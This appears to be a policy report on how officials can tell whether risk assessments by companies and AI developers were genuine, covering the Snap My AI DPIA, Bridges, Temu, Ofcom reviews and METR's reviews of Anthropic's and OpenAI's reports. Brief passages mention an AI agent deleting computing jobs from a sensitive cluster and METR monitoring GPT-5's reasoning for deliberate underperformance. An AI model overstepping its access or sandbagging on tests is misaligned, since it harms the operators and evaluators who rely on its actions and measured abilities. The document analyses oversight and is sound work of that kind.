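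Staff sometimes write an assessment mainly so that the company has something to produce if a regulator asks. Such an assessment tends to be written after the decision it was supposed to inform. It would fit almost any similar product, and it led to no changes in the product. An official can look for each of these signs in ordinary business records.

| Sign | Records to compare | Possible innocent explanation |
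|---|---|---|
| The assessment came after the decision | The document's version history and the date of the launch approval | The team gave managers its findings in meetings and wrote them up later |
| It would fit any similar product | The reports on the previous model and on rivals' models | The products really are alike |
| Nothing changed because of it | Options the team rejected; safeguards, each with a named owner and a deadline | The designers had already dealt with the risks |

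An official can quickly test how specific a report is by replacing "Heron" with the name of a rival's model and counting the sentences that become false. "Heron solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks, most of them involving outdated web software" would become false, but "Malicious actors may attempt to misuse the model" would stay true because it could describe either model.

European data protection law has required written assessments since 2018, and regulators and judges have dealt with several that came late or had little connection to the product.

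### What Article 35 of the GDPR requires

The EU's data protection law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is better known as the GDPR. Under Article 35, an organisation that plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk must first carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU, in the part of its own GDPR headed *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*. Both versions require the organisation to do this "prior to the processing", and the DPIA must contain:

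- a systematic description of what the organisation plans to do with the data, and why
- an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people
- the measures planned to address those risks

Under Article 36, the organisation must also consult the regulator before starting the project if the DPIA indicates that it would be high-risk without safeguards. Read literally, this would cover nearly every DPIA, since only high-risk projects need one. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities instead require consultation when the risk is still high after the planned safeguards.

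The rating for remaining risk is therefore one of the most important entries in a DPIA. If it is "high", the organisation must consult the regulator, which has up to eight weeks to advise, or longer in complex cases. If it is "medium", the organisation can go ahead. This gives organisations an incentive to write "medium", but Snap, the company behind Snapchat, wrote "high" and launched anyway.

### Snap's chatbot

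Snap released My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to paying subscribers in February 2023. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, investigated whether Snap had assessed the risks properly. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) contains an unusually full history of Snap's data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

Snap began considering an AI feature in January. It dated its first DPIA Friday 24 February and launched the chatbot, My AI, the following Monday. The second version came six days before Snap opened My AI to all its British users in April. Snap dated the third version 19 May, the day the ICO formally demanded every version, and the fourth 26 May, the day Snap sent it to the ICO. The fifth arrived on 22 November, nearly seven weeks after the ICO proposed to bar Snap from using British users' data for the chatbot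 until it produced a proper DPIA.

The first two versions preceded the launches, so Snap had done some assessment "prior to the processing". But a DPIA finished on the last working day before a launch is unlikely to change much about the product. The later versions followed the regulator's letters quite closely. Snap had described the DPIA as a "live document" that it was updating as it learned from the launch. That is reasonable for a new product, but it doesn't explain why the detailed version took until November.

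The differences between the versions are large.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratings | Single words, with no reasons | Likelihood and severity of each risk, with reasons |
| Number of users | Unspecified | Daily and monthly figures for the UK, the EU and the world |
| Users aged 13 to 17 | Described the risks as "compounded" for them; the first two versions listed no extra protection | Specific protections, and a check against the 15 principles of the ICO's children's code |
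| Other possible safeguards | None | Options that Snap considered, and why it rejected them |
| Secrecy of conversations | Said that company policies virtually eliminated the risk, without explaining how | Specific limits on access by staff and suppliers |

The lack of protections for teenagers was serious because about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users in Britain between 1 March and 18 April 2023 were aged 13 to 17. Snap also moved a warning not to share sensitive information from the notice that new users saw to a support page. It didn't explain the move in the DPIA, although there was evidence that people were sharing such information.

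#### Four copies of the same mistake

All four early versions rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it "accepted". That rating meant Snap should have consulted the ICO before launching. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that staff had settled on "medium" at meetings between 22 and 24 February, that someone had recorded the rating wrongly, and that nobody noticed the mistake as it passed from version to version.

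The ICO accepted Snap's explanation, but remarked that such an important error had survived four times in a process Snap called rigorous. Snap may well have been telling the truth, but if so, its explanation is evidence that the DPIA had little influence. Anyone who had relied on the document to approve the launch would have seen a high risk to children and asked about it. The decision to launch was evidently made in the meetings.

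Snap also told the ICO that its detailed privacy and risk assessments were in separate internal documents. A thin formal assessment therefore doesn't prove that a company gave the risks little thought, and a regulator should look at the working papers before concluding that it did.

#### Why the case closed

The ICO closed the case in May 2024 because Snap's fifth DPIA met the requirements of Article 35. The order it had threatened would have required Snap to produce such a DPIA. The ICO's criticisms of the earlier versions were provisional, and it never made a final finding that they had broken the law.

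The ICO also did not endorse Snap's conclusions. In the fifth version of its assessment, Snap argued that people would, if anything, be more tentative with My AI than with a search engine. The ICO accepted this only as evidence that Snap had considered the question, and took no view on whether it was right.

Closing the case made sense given what the ICO could usefully order, but the compliant DPIA came almost nine months after the launch. If regulators always accept a good replacement, a company can launch with a poor assessment and do it properly only if someone complains. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told companies to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market.

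An official judging good faith at launch needs the version that existed on launch day. The later, fifth version shows that Snap could write a detailed assessment and act on it. Snap put a revised notice on users' phones in December 2023, and by February 2024 parents could switch My AI off for their children. Nothing in the ICO's account suggests that Snap could not have done both a year earlier.

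### A wrong premise and a missing alternative

South Wales Police wrote a more serious DPIA but still failed. Between May 2017 and April 2019, the force used live facial recognition about 50 times at public events. According to the Court of Appeal's press summary, it scanned an estimated 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people the police were not looking for. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice, took the force to court.

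In its data protection impact assessment, South Wales Police explained how its facial recognition system worked and said it intended to scan as many people as possible. It also discussed Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and concluded that its use of the cameras would comply. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the interference with privacy was unlawful because the rules left officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist. Because the force had assumed that it was complying with Article 8, it had failed to assess the risks that came from this freedom or to plan measures against them.

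The lower court had ruled for the police, but it supplied a useful test. An organisation fails in its duty if its DPIA starts from a "demonstrably false" premise or if the work behind it is "clearly lacking". A company can fail the first part of that test through a sincere mistake. Anthropic, for example, assumed its safety filters covered all traffic while they were off on its contractor platforms. A developer that makes such an assumption may reason well from it and still assess a system different from the one in use. An official can list the premises an assessment depends on and ask who checked each one, and when.

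The police also lost on timing. Before adopting a new policy, British public bodies must consider whether it might discriminate. The force produced a witness statement from a man who had worked for the software's maker, saying that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces. The Court of Appeal noted that the police had obtained this statement only after Bridges sued. The judges objected that the police had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, although they had no clear evidence that it was.

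AI regulators will often face the same situation. Tests that a developer runs after the first official letter may show that its model is safe, and the regulator should welcome them, but they can't show that the developer had good grounds for thinking it was safe on release day.

In a pilot, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, fitted GPS ankle tags to up to 600 migrants on immigration bail. The ICO (2024) issued an enforcement notice and a warning because the ministry had not properly assessed how intrusive constant tracking was, or how it might affect vulnerable people. The ministry couldn't adequately explain why the tracking was necessary, and it had no evidence that it had considered less intrusive methods. More than two months after the pilot ended, the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, said that organisations must do this work "from the outset, not as an afterthought".

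People making a real decision usually have at least two options. For Heron, the alternatives might include releasing it later, to fewer customers or without the ability to run code. If nobody at the company wrote about any of them, the assessment probably wasn't part of a decision.

These cases show how a DPIA can fail, but not how many do. The law doesn't generally require organisations to publish their DPIAs, and regulators see only some of them, so the ones that reach a court or an enforcement notice are a poor sample. Regulators of online platforms can better judge how often assessments fail because they collect them in bulk.

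### Temu's general information

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must assess the risks that their own services create. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the shopping site Temu failed to do this properly, basing its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own marketplace.

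The European Commission got specific evidence by having an independent testing organisation buy products on Temu. A very high percentage of the chargers it bought failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and choke a child. The Commission concluded that Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and had not properly examined whether its recommendation system or its programme for paying influencers might spread them.

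Temu is large enough to have bought and tested a selection of chargers itself, so lack of resources is a weak excuse. This doesn't establish that Temu avoided looking on purpose, but the Commission didn't need to decide whether it had, because the Act requires a diligent assessment whatever the company's motives.

Temu called the fine disproportionate. According to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*, it said the decision concerned its first assessment under the Act and didn't reflect its current systems. A first assessment under a new law deserves some patience about format and detail, but it is harder to excuse a company for failing to examine its own marketplace.

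The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reported on 26 October that the Commission had accepted Temu's plan to put things right. Temu promised a risk analysis tailored to its platform, with reliable measures of whether its safeguards work, and has four months to carry out the plan. In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* announced that the safeguards themselves appeared inadequate, including the product checks and the penalties for sellers. That finding is preliminary, but it fits the earlier one, since a company that hasn't measured how many dangerous chargers it sells can't easily tell whether its checks are catching them.

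An AI developer could write the same sort of assessment by filling it with published research on how language models in general might help hackers. Even if all of it were true, a reader would learn nothing about Heron.

### Ofcom's 104 records

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, checks whether online services have carried out "suitable and sufficient" risk assessments under the Online Safety Act. In 2025 it collected 104 of them. *New Year, New Risk Assessment*, a summary by the law firm Katten, reports that 72 covered illegal content and 32 covered harm to children, with more than 10,000 pages in all.

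Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) review found notable problems in how companies had assessed risks and kept records. Ofcom told them to base their decisions on relevant evidence, analyse their own features better, show why they trusted their safeguards and govern risk appropriately. If no one is responsible for a risk, it is hard to see who would act on the assessment. *Lessons in online safety*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, adds that companies should update their assessments for new AI.

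Reading many assessments together, Ofcom also found that not one service had rated itself "high" risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm material, according to *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*, from the trade association techUK. Any one company might have had good reasons for a lower rating, but it is much less likely that they all did, and Ofcom found the reasons for low ratings weak. Regulators should compare AI developers' ratings of their own models in the same way.

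The results may not represent the industry, because Ofcom chose which services to ask. They also may not reflect current practice, since these were the companies' first assessments under a new law. Because the assessments concern online safety, they are only indirect evidence about the quality of DPIAs.

#### What happened to the weak ones

Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) reports that all 11 platforms about which the regulator had serious concerns submitted a revised assessment or further information. *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025), by the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, argues that by challenging so few, Ofcom appears to have tacitly endorsed the risk ratings of most platforms. Ofcom promised the companies individual feedback and threatened enforcement if they didn't improve, so leaving a rating unchallenged did not quite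 amount to approving it. Still, a company will probably keep its "low" rating if it has heard no objection.

One of the improved assessments was Snapchat's. Ofcom says the revision means the company will have to adopt a broad range of safety measures, because the measures must match the risks it has identified. Snap has twice produced a much better assessment after a British regulator objected, in 2023 and again in 2025. This gives regulators good reason to expect Snap to cooperate when challenged, and the next one should therefore ask early.

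After Ofcom raised concerns, the file-sharing service Pixeldrain reassessed its risk and began using software that recognises known images of child sexual abuse, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services*. When a company revises its assessment but not its product, a regulator has to wonder whether anyone outside the legal department knew about the revision.

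### Dates in AI releases

Whether a late date counts against a developer depends on the law. Under Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026), a new service has three months after launch to complete its assessment, so a date within that period does not count against it. Existing services must update their assessments *before* making any significant change.

AI rules mostly follow the stricter pattern. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. A large developer's framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The EU Code, however, allows a model report to be up to 15 business days late, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office has the full document.

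The date on a published report can make an assessment look earlier or later than it was. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its report but said it had tested the model beforehand. OpenAI launched its deep research tool to its highest-paying subscribers on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February, as it extended the tool to cheaper plans. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had done its safety testing before the first launch. If so, its managers had the results in time and only the public had to wait. A regulator needs to know which findings the people who approved the launch had, so it should ask for the version of the assessment they were given and for the approval itself.

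Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release. An assessment done in March can still influence the design, but the model will have changed by a June release. If the assessment is done in the last week, it covers the right model, but the launch date is already public and the findings are harder to act on. It is sensible to do most of the work early, then repeat the important tests on the final version and list what has changed since. It also helps if managers write down at the start, before committing to a launch date, which results would delay the launch.

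#### Use inside the company

A model may be dangerous before its release. Suppose Heron's developer gives the model to all its engineers on 1 March, starts the risk assessment on 20 April and releases the model on 3 June. The assessment starts well before the release, but 50 days after Heron began working on the company's own code. An AI agent deleted Anthropic computing jobs from a sensitive cluster, which shows that things can go wrong during internal use.

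Someone has to use a model to assess it, but that justifies access only for a small team on isolated computers, not for 2,000 engineers, as with Heron. A short assessment before wide internal use, covering what Heron can reach and who is watching it, would be enough to inform that decision, and the fuller one can follow. Officials receive California's summaries of risk from internal use only about every three months, so the summaries alone won't show the order of events. The regulator should therefore ask for the date staff first got access.

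### Text carried over from the last model

Developers release new models every few months and usually reuse parts of earlier reports. This makes sense when two models are alike, because much of the old analysis still applies and rewriting it leaves staff less time for testing. Stable wording also helps readers see what is new.

The law allows this argument up to a point. Article 35 allows a single DPIA to cover similar operations with similar high risks. The EU Code lets a signatory skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, such as one that has already had the full assessment. Among other conditions, the new model must score essentially no higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks and have no known differences likely to raise the risk.

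So the amount of repeated text reveals little. Suppose 340 of the 400 sentences in the report on Heron 2 are identical to sentences in the old report. That would be fine if the models barely differed. But Heron 2 can browse the web, and one of the repeated sentences is "The model cannot retrieve information from outside its training data," which was true of Heron and is now false. A single sentence like that is better evidence that nobody reconsidered the old analysis than the 85% overlap is. An official can find it by listing what changed between the models and checking every repeated claim that depends on one of those changes.

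Some parts of a report stay accurate longer than others. A description of how a criminal might make a nerve agent can stay the same for years, but test results apply only to the model tested, and a list of safeguards is reliable only if someone has recently checked that they were running. Copied text can also contain errors that hurt the company, as Snap's "high" rating shows, so stale wording isn't necessarily self-serving.

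Reusing an earlier assessment can also hide gradual change. Suppose Heron solved 40% of the hacking tasks when the developer tested it fully, and the developer's threshold is 50%. Each successor scores three percentage points more than the last, and each time the developer writes that the new model is "not materially different from its predecessor". The fourth successor scores 52%. Each statement was defensible, yet the model has crossed the threshold without a new assessment. Developers should therefore compare each new model with the last one that had a full assessment.

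Reusing old evidence is acceptable when the developer has explained why it still holds for the new model. The explanation might take a page, and it should be easy to write if the models really are alike.

### What changed because of the assessment

The best sign that an assessment mattered is a decision that would have gone differently without it. OpenAI updated GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's test about DNA orders, which is a good example because the finding, the update and the new test all came before SecureBio's final report.

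Officials can check plans for safeguards in a similar way if the plans contain specific commitments. "The head of platform security will extend the filters to code execution by 14 May, and release waits until then" names a person, a date and a consequence, so an official can check on 15 May whether the filters were extended. "We will continue to monitor misuse" doesn't commit anyone to anything an official could check.

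A developer can fake this sign too. It can omit a safeguard it had already planned from the first draft, then add it to the second as if in response to the assessment. The product plans would reveal this if they listed the safeguard before the assessment began.

The absence of any change is weaker evidence, at least for one model, because good designers deal with many risks early and some models are not dangerous enough to need anything more. A long record is more informative. Suppose a serious assessment has a 20% chance of leading to some visible change, such as a delay, a restriction or a new filter. If releases are independent, a developer whose assessments are all serious would still have about an 11% chance of making no visible change across ten releases, and about a 1% chance across 20. The 20% is a guess, and a regulator would need to compare several developers to improve on it. But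 a company that has released 20 models and can't identify anything it did differently because of an assessment should have to explain what the assessments were for.

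## Comparing the assessment with the developer's internal records

A developer can change its product because of an assessment and still hold something back in the written version. Suppose Heron's developer writes that Heron "does not reach our cyber threshold", although the head of testing privately thinks it probably does. A year later, an outside laboratory runs better tests and finds that Heron falls short of the threshold. The sentence was true, but the developer misled its readers by claiming a confidence that its own expert didn't have.

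Whether a risk assessment is candid depends on how it compares with what the developer knew when writing it. Outside tests can't establish this because they only compare the assessment with the model. Nearly all the evidence of what the developer knew is inside the company, and it has to date from the time of the decision. If managers approved the model on 3 June, a test result from 10 June can't show what they believed when they approved it.

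### Records of what the authors knew

An official can start by comparing the public version of an assessment with the unredacted one. The official has to look for changed wording as well as deletions, because readers of the public version can see a black bar but can't tell when a company has softened a sentence. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), along with further written and spoken evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it again received the unredacted text and checked what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

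Suppose an official finds 16 places where the two versions of Heron's assessment are worded differently, although the original words contained nothing secret. In 14 of them, the public wording makes Heron look safer. If each change were equally likely to make Heron look safer or less safe, at least 14 of the 16 would make it look safer only about twice in a thousand times. This calculation doesn't work for genuine redactions. The details of a successful attack are both alarming and dangerous to publish, so even scrupulous security staff will remove more bad news than good.

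The company wrote even the unredacted version for readers, so an official may need to check the records behind it. Test logs record what Heron did, but they are evidence about candour only if someone had seen them. Heron's score of 71 with a third set of tools might have been in a folder that one engineer opened, or on a slide at the meeting where managers approved the release. Calendars, slide decks and the access records of shared folders can usually show who saw the score.

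Internal messages are good evidence of what people thought, because staff wrote them before anyone was asking questions. They are also easy to misread without context. For example, "Heron owned the whole network" sounds damning to a reader who doesn't know that the network was a demonstration with no passwords. If officials routinely collect every message, staff will also learn to discuss awkward results by phone. Officials can reduce this risk, and have less to read, by requesting only some messages, such as those that the people who approved the release sent each other in the two weeks before it.

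Interviews can clear up an ambiguous message. It helps to interview testers separately, and before interviewing their managers, because colleagues who discuss an event tend to settle on one account of it. Regulators can usefully ask each tester what they would have written differently if they had been the only author.

A written checklist is useful because a developer would have to answer falsely to hide something it could otherwise leave out. The managers who kept code execution out of Heron's assessment could avoid mentioning the engineer's informal trial, but they would have to lie to hide it if an official asked, "Has anyone at the company seen Heron do markedly better with tools that the assessment leaves out?" If a named executive must sign the answers, the executive also has a reason to ask the engineers first. That reason is much weaker if the answers are given only "to the best of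 my knowledge", unless the form also asks what the executive did to find out.

All these methods depend on officials knowing what to ask for. A whistleblower can tell them that a particular test exists, or that someone renamed a folder in May. Whistleblowers may know only part of what happened, or have a grievance, so an official should treat what they say as a reason to request specific records. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. This protection does not list reports to private evaluators such as METR.

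### Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2"

The best public example of such a comparison concerns one sentence in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. The company then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

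The number 2 matters because Anthropic had used it to set a threshold in its policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

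METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible, because companies set early warning thresholds to be crossed before the danger arrives.

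Brinsa reports that METR also used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

An invented margin of error shows how much the missing hedge could matter. Suppose Anthropic's staff had put the factor at 1.97, with a standard error of 0.2. They would then have thought there was about a 44% chance that the true factor was above 2. If they had lowered their estimate to 1.8 because they suspected the first figure was too high, the chance would still have been about 16%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would be the best single guess in both cases. But a reader of that sentence would think the question was settled, even though its writers thought the factor might well be above 2.

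#### What the change of wording leaves open

The difference between the two versions is good evidence that the public wording was overconfident, but much weaker evidence that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead.

The hedge could have been cut innocently. The central estimate was below 2 and the company suspected that even this was too high, so a busy editor condensing the technical discussion for the public could have treated the hedge as a detail. Whether Anthropic had reached the threshold also depends on the earlier rate it uses for comparison. According to Brinsa, METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

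On the other hand, the hedge contained no technical secret, and it concerned the only number discussed that had consequences under the company's own policy. It was also not the first change of this kind. When METR (2026) reviewed the February report in May, it found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing survey answer as reassuring. Slips in the same direction in two consecutive reports deserve more suspicion than a single slip, although a team that sincerely expects good news could make both.

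Anthropic's conduct with METR is the strongest evidence of good faith here. Anthropic gave METR, its critic, the private text, and the embarrassing sentence was still published even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review. A company that wanted to hide the difference could easily have done so at either point.

To learn more, an official would need the drafting history of that sentence, which would show who removed the hedge, when they did it, and whether they had seen the indicator behind the 1.97. It would matter a great deal if a manager had overruled a researcher's objection. An outside reader doesn't have this history, and METR's published findings don't answer these questions either.

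Anthropic's later statements moved closer to METR's view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic put the speed-up at at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's review, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". That is enough under its policy, which counts expectations as well as observations, but the August sentence concerned only how fast research was already going.

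#### A message that would be easy to misuse

Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that they worked about 12 times faster with the company's best internal model. An investigator who found those polls next to "not yet by a factor of 2" might think they proved bad faith.

The two numbers measure different things, and Cotra explains how a large gain for individual researchers can produce a much smaller gain for the company. Better models come from better methods and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up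 in methods, which gives a range of four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work.

On that reasoning, 12 and 2 are roughly consistent. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, though they believed the tools were making them faster. Before quoting an internal message against a developer, an official should therefore establish what quantity the writer meant.

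### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR published its review of the August report alongside a much larger study of whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, who were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests, according to Brinsa, though the access was better than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

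Its main conclusion was that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence is public. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

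A cautious reader could conclude from the public numbers alone that the acceleration was modest. METR was more confident in the acceleration because it had seen evidence it could not publish. Anthropic had redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. The redactions make it especially hard to judge what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, but Cotra notes that METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause are missing. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted text, so even an expert colleague had to take this on trust.

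Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, and told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions don't show that the hidden evidence was unfavourable to Anthropic. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to read it. Anthropic also didn't prevent the conclusion from being published, although it was worse for the company than its own August wording. But the redactions mean that readers can't properly dispute METR's conclusion, because if someone thinks 1.4 is the better figure, METR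 can only answer that it has seen evidence they haven't.

### From paper reviews to embedded evaluators

The sentence about a factor of 2 became known because METR had access to the private report and other internal data. Most outside reviewers have had access to less information, and the rules on publication have varied as much as the access.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator could use | Who controlled publication |
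|---|---|---|
| METR's paper review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, summer 2025 | The model, its written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | OpenAI's approval was required |
| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | METR decided its conclusions; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
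| METR team with employee-like access at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Most of what an employee could see | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors embedded at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | They publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |

A reviewer comparing two versions of a text can find bad reasoning and differences between the versions, but not a result that the authors left out of both. After hearing from Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor wording changes and clarifications and improved part of their method, but changed none of their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, because readers would otherwise have to guess what happened between the draft and the published review.

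#### The GPT-5 checklist

When METR evaluated GPT-5, it tested the model and used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. Facts about the model that only OpenAI knew could have made those results unreliable, so METR introduced an "assurance checklist" of questions for the company. The answers increased METR's confidence that the measured abilities and the monitoring results were not misleading.

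Questioning a developer takes little effort and can uncover knowledge that no test will reveal. When METR questioned OpenAI, answering took some staff time and did not require OpenAI to hand over its training data. But METR mostly had to take the answers on trust, and a dishonest developer could have given the same ones.

The public also can't judge how probing the questions were. Lucas Sato, a METR researcher, said the material METR removed from its report included further details of the checklist and its specific language. Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. A regulator that used such a checklist could publish the questions and keep only the answers confidential. Other developers would then know what they would have to answer, and critics could suggest missing questions.

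#### Evaluators inside the company

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced the METR team and compared its six members to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Its stated reason for the arrangement is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to "close the gap" between what outsiders and insiders understand. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic, but evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

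OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

An embedded evaluator can notice things that nobody would have sent to an outsider. For example, the evaluator can sit in a meeting where a team discusses a worrying result, then check three months later whether that result appears in the assessment. The evaluator can also compare the assessment with internal records before publication, when the developer can still correct the text. If the METR team had been at Anthropic in July with this access, it could have asked about the missing hedge while the August report was still a draft.

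The agreed scope is the main thing to examine in OpenAI's arrangement. If an assessor may look only at cyber testing, it can't tell whether the company left manipulation out of its assessment for a bad reason. Requests for delay also matter, because a two-week delay is harmless in a study of general trends but could mean a warning about a particular model comes out after the model's release.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

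Evaluators depend heavily on staff who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

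The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. An employee with a legitimate reason to speak to an evaluator can still send it something the rules forbid, and a company can apply a real rule selectively to people it finds troublesome. The evidence needed to decide would again be internal, such as the text of the policy, the messages to METR, and records of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. An official with those records could check whether the company punished the three more harshly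 than people who broke the same rule on a subject unrelated to safety.

Whoever is right, other OpenAI employees who know about an omitted result now have to wonder which ways of telling METR are safe. OpenAI could reduce that worry by giving staff a written list of what they may share with embedded assessors without asking first. A regulator should want to see such a list from any developer that relies on outside evaluators, because an evaluator will learn less than its access suggests if everyone it interviews is nervous about talking.

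### What officials can demand

Regulators with legal powers can examine a developer's records without being invited. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information by a deadline. If the reply isn't enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate the model, with access that can extend to source code. A provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

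The AI Office has been using information requests since 24 August 2026, about three weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It reportedly considers developers' earlier voluntary disclosures insufficient.

These powers make up for a weakness in the model report. The Code entitles the AI Office to an unredacted copy, but the developer still chooses what the report includes. The AI Office can use an information request to get the underlying records, and the developer risks a fine if its answer is incomplete.

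What officials receive depends largely on how they word the request. If they ask for "all documents about cyber risk", Heron's developer could lawfully send 40,000 files and bury the important one. They would do better to ask for the slides and test results shown to the people who approved the release on 3 June, along with any written objections. In a case like Anthropic's, they could ask for every draft of one sentence and the names of those who edited it. EU whistleblower protections also cover reports of breaches of the AI Act, and officials could learn from a single tip which documents to name.

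British officials are in a weaker position, and a parliamentary committee found gaps in November 2026. The AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' agreement, and no British law gives it a power like the one in Article 91. The institute's hacking tests changed Anthropic's own risk rating, so voluntary access can produce important findings about what a model does. Voluntary access is much less useful for finding out whether a company was candid, because a developer with something to hide can decline to share its messages and drafts, and officials can then do nothing more.

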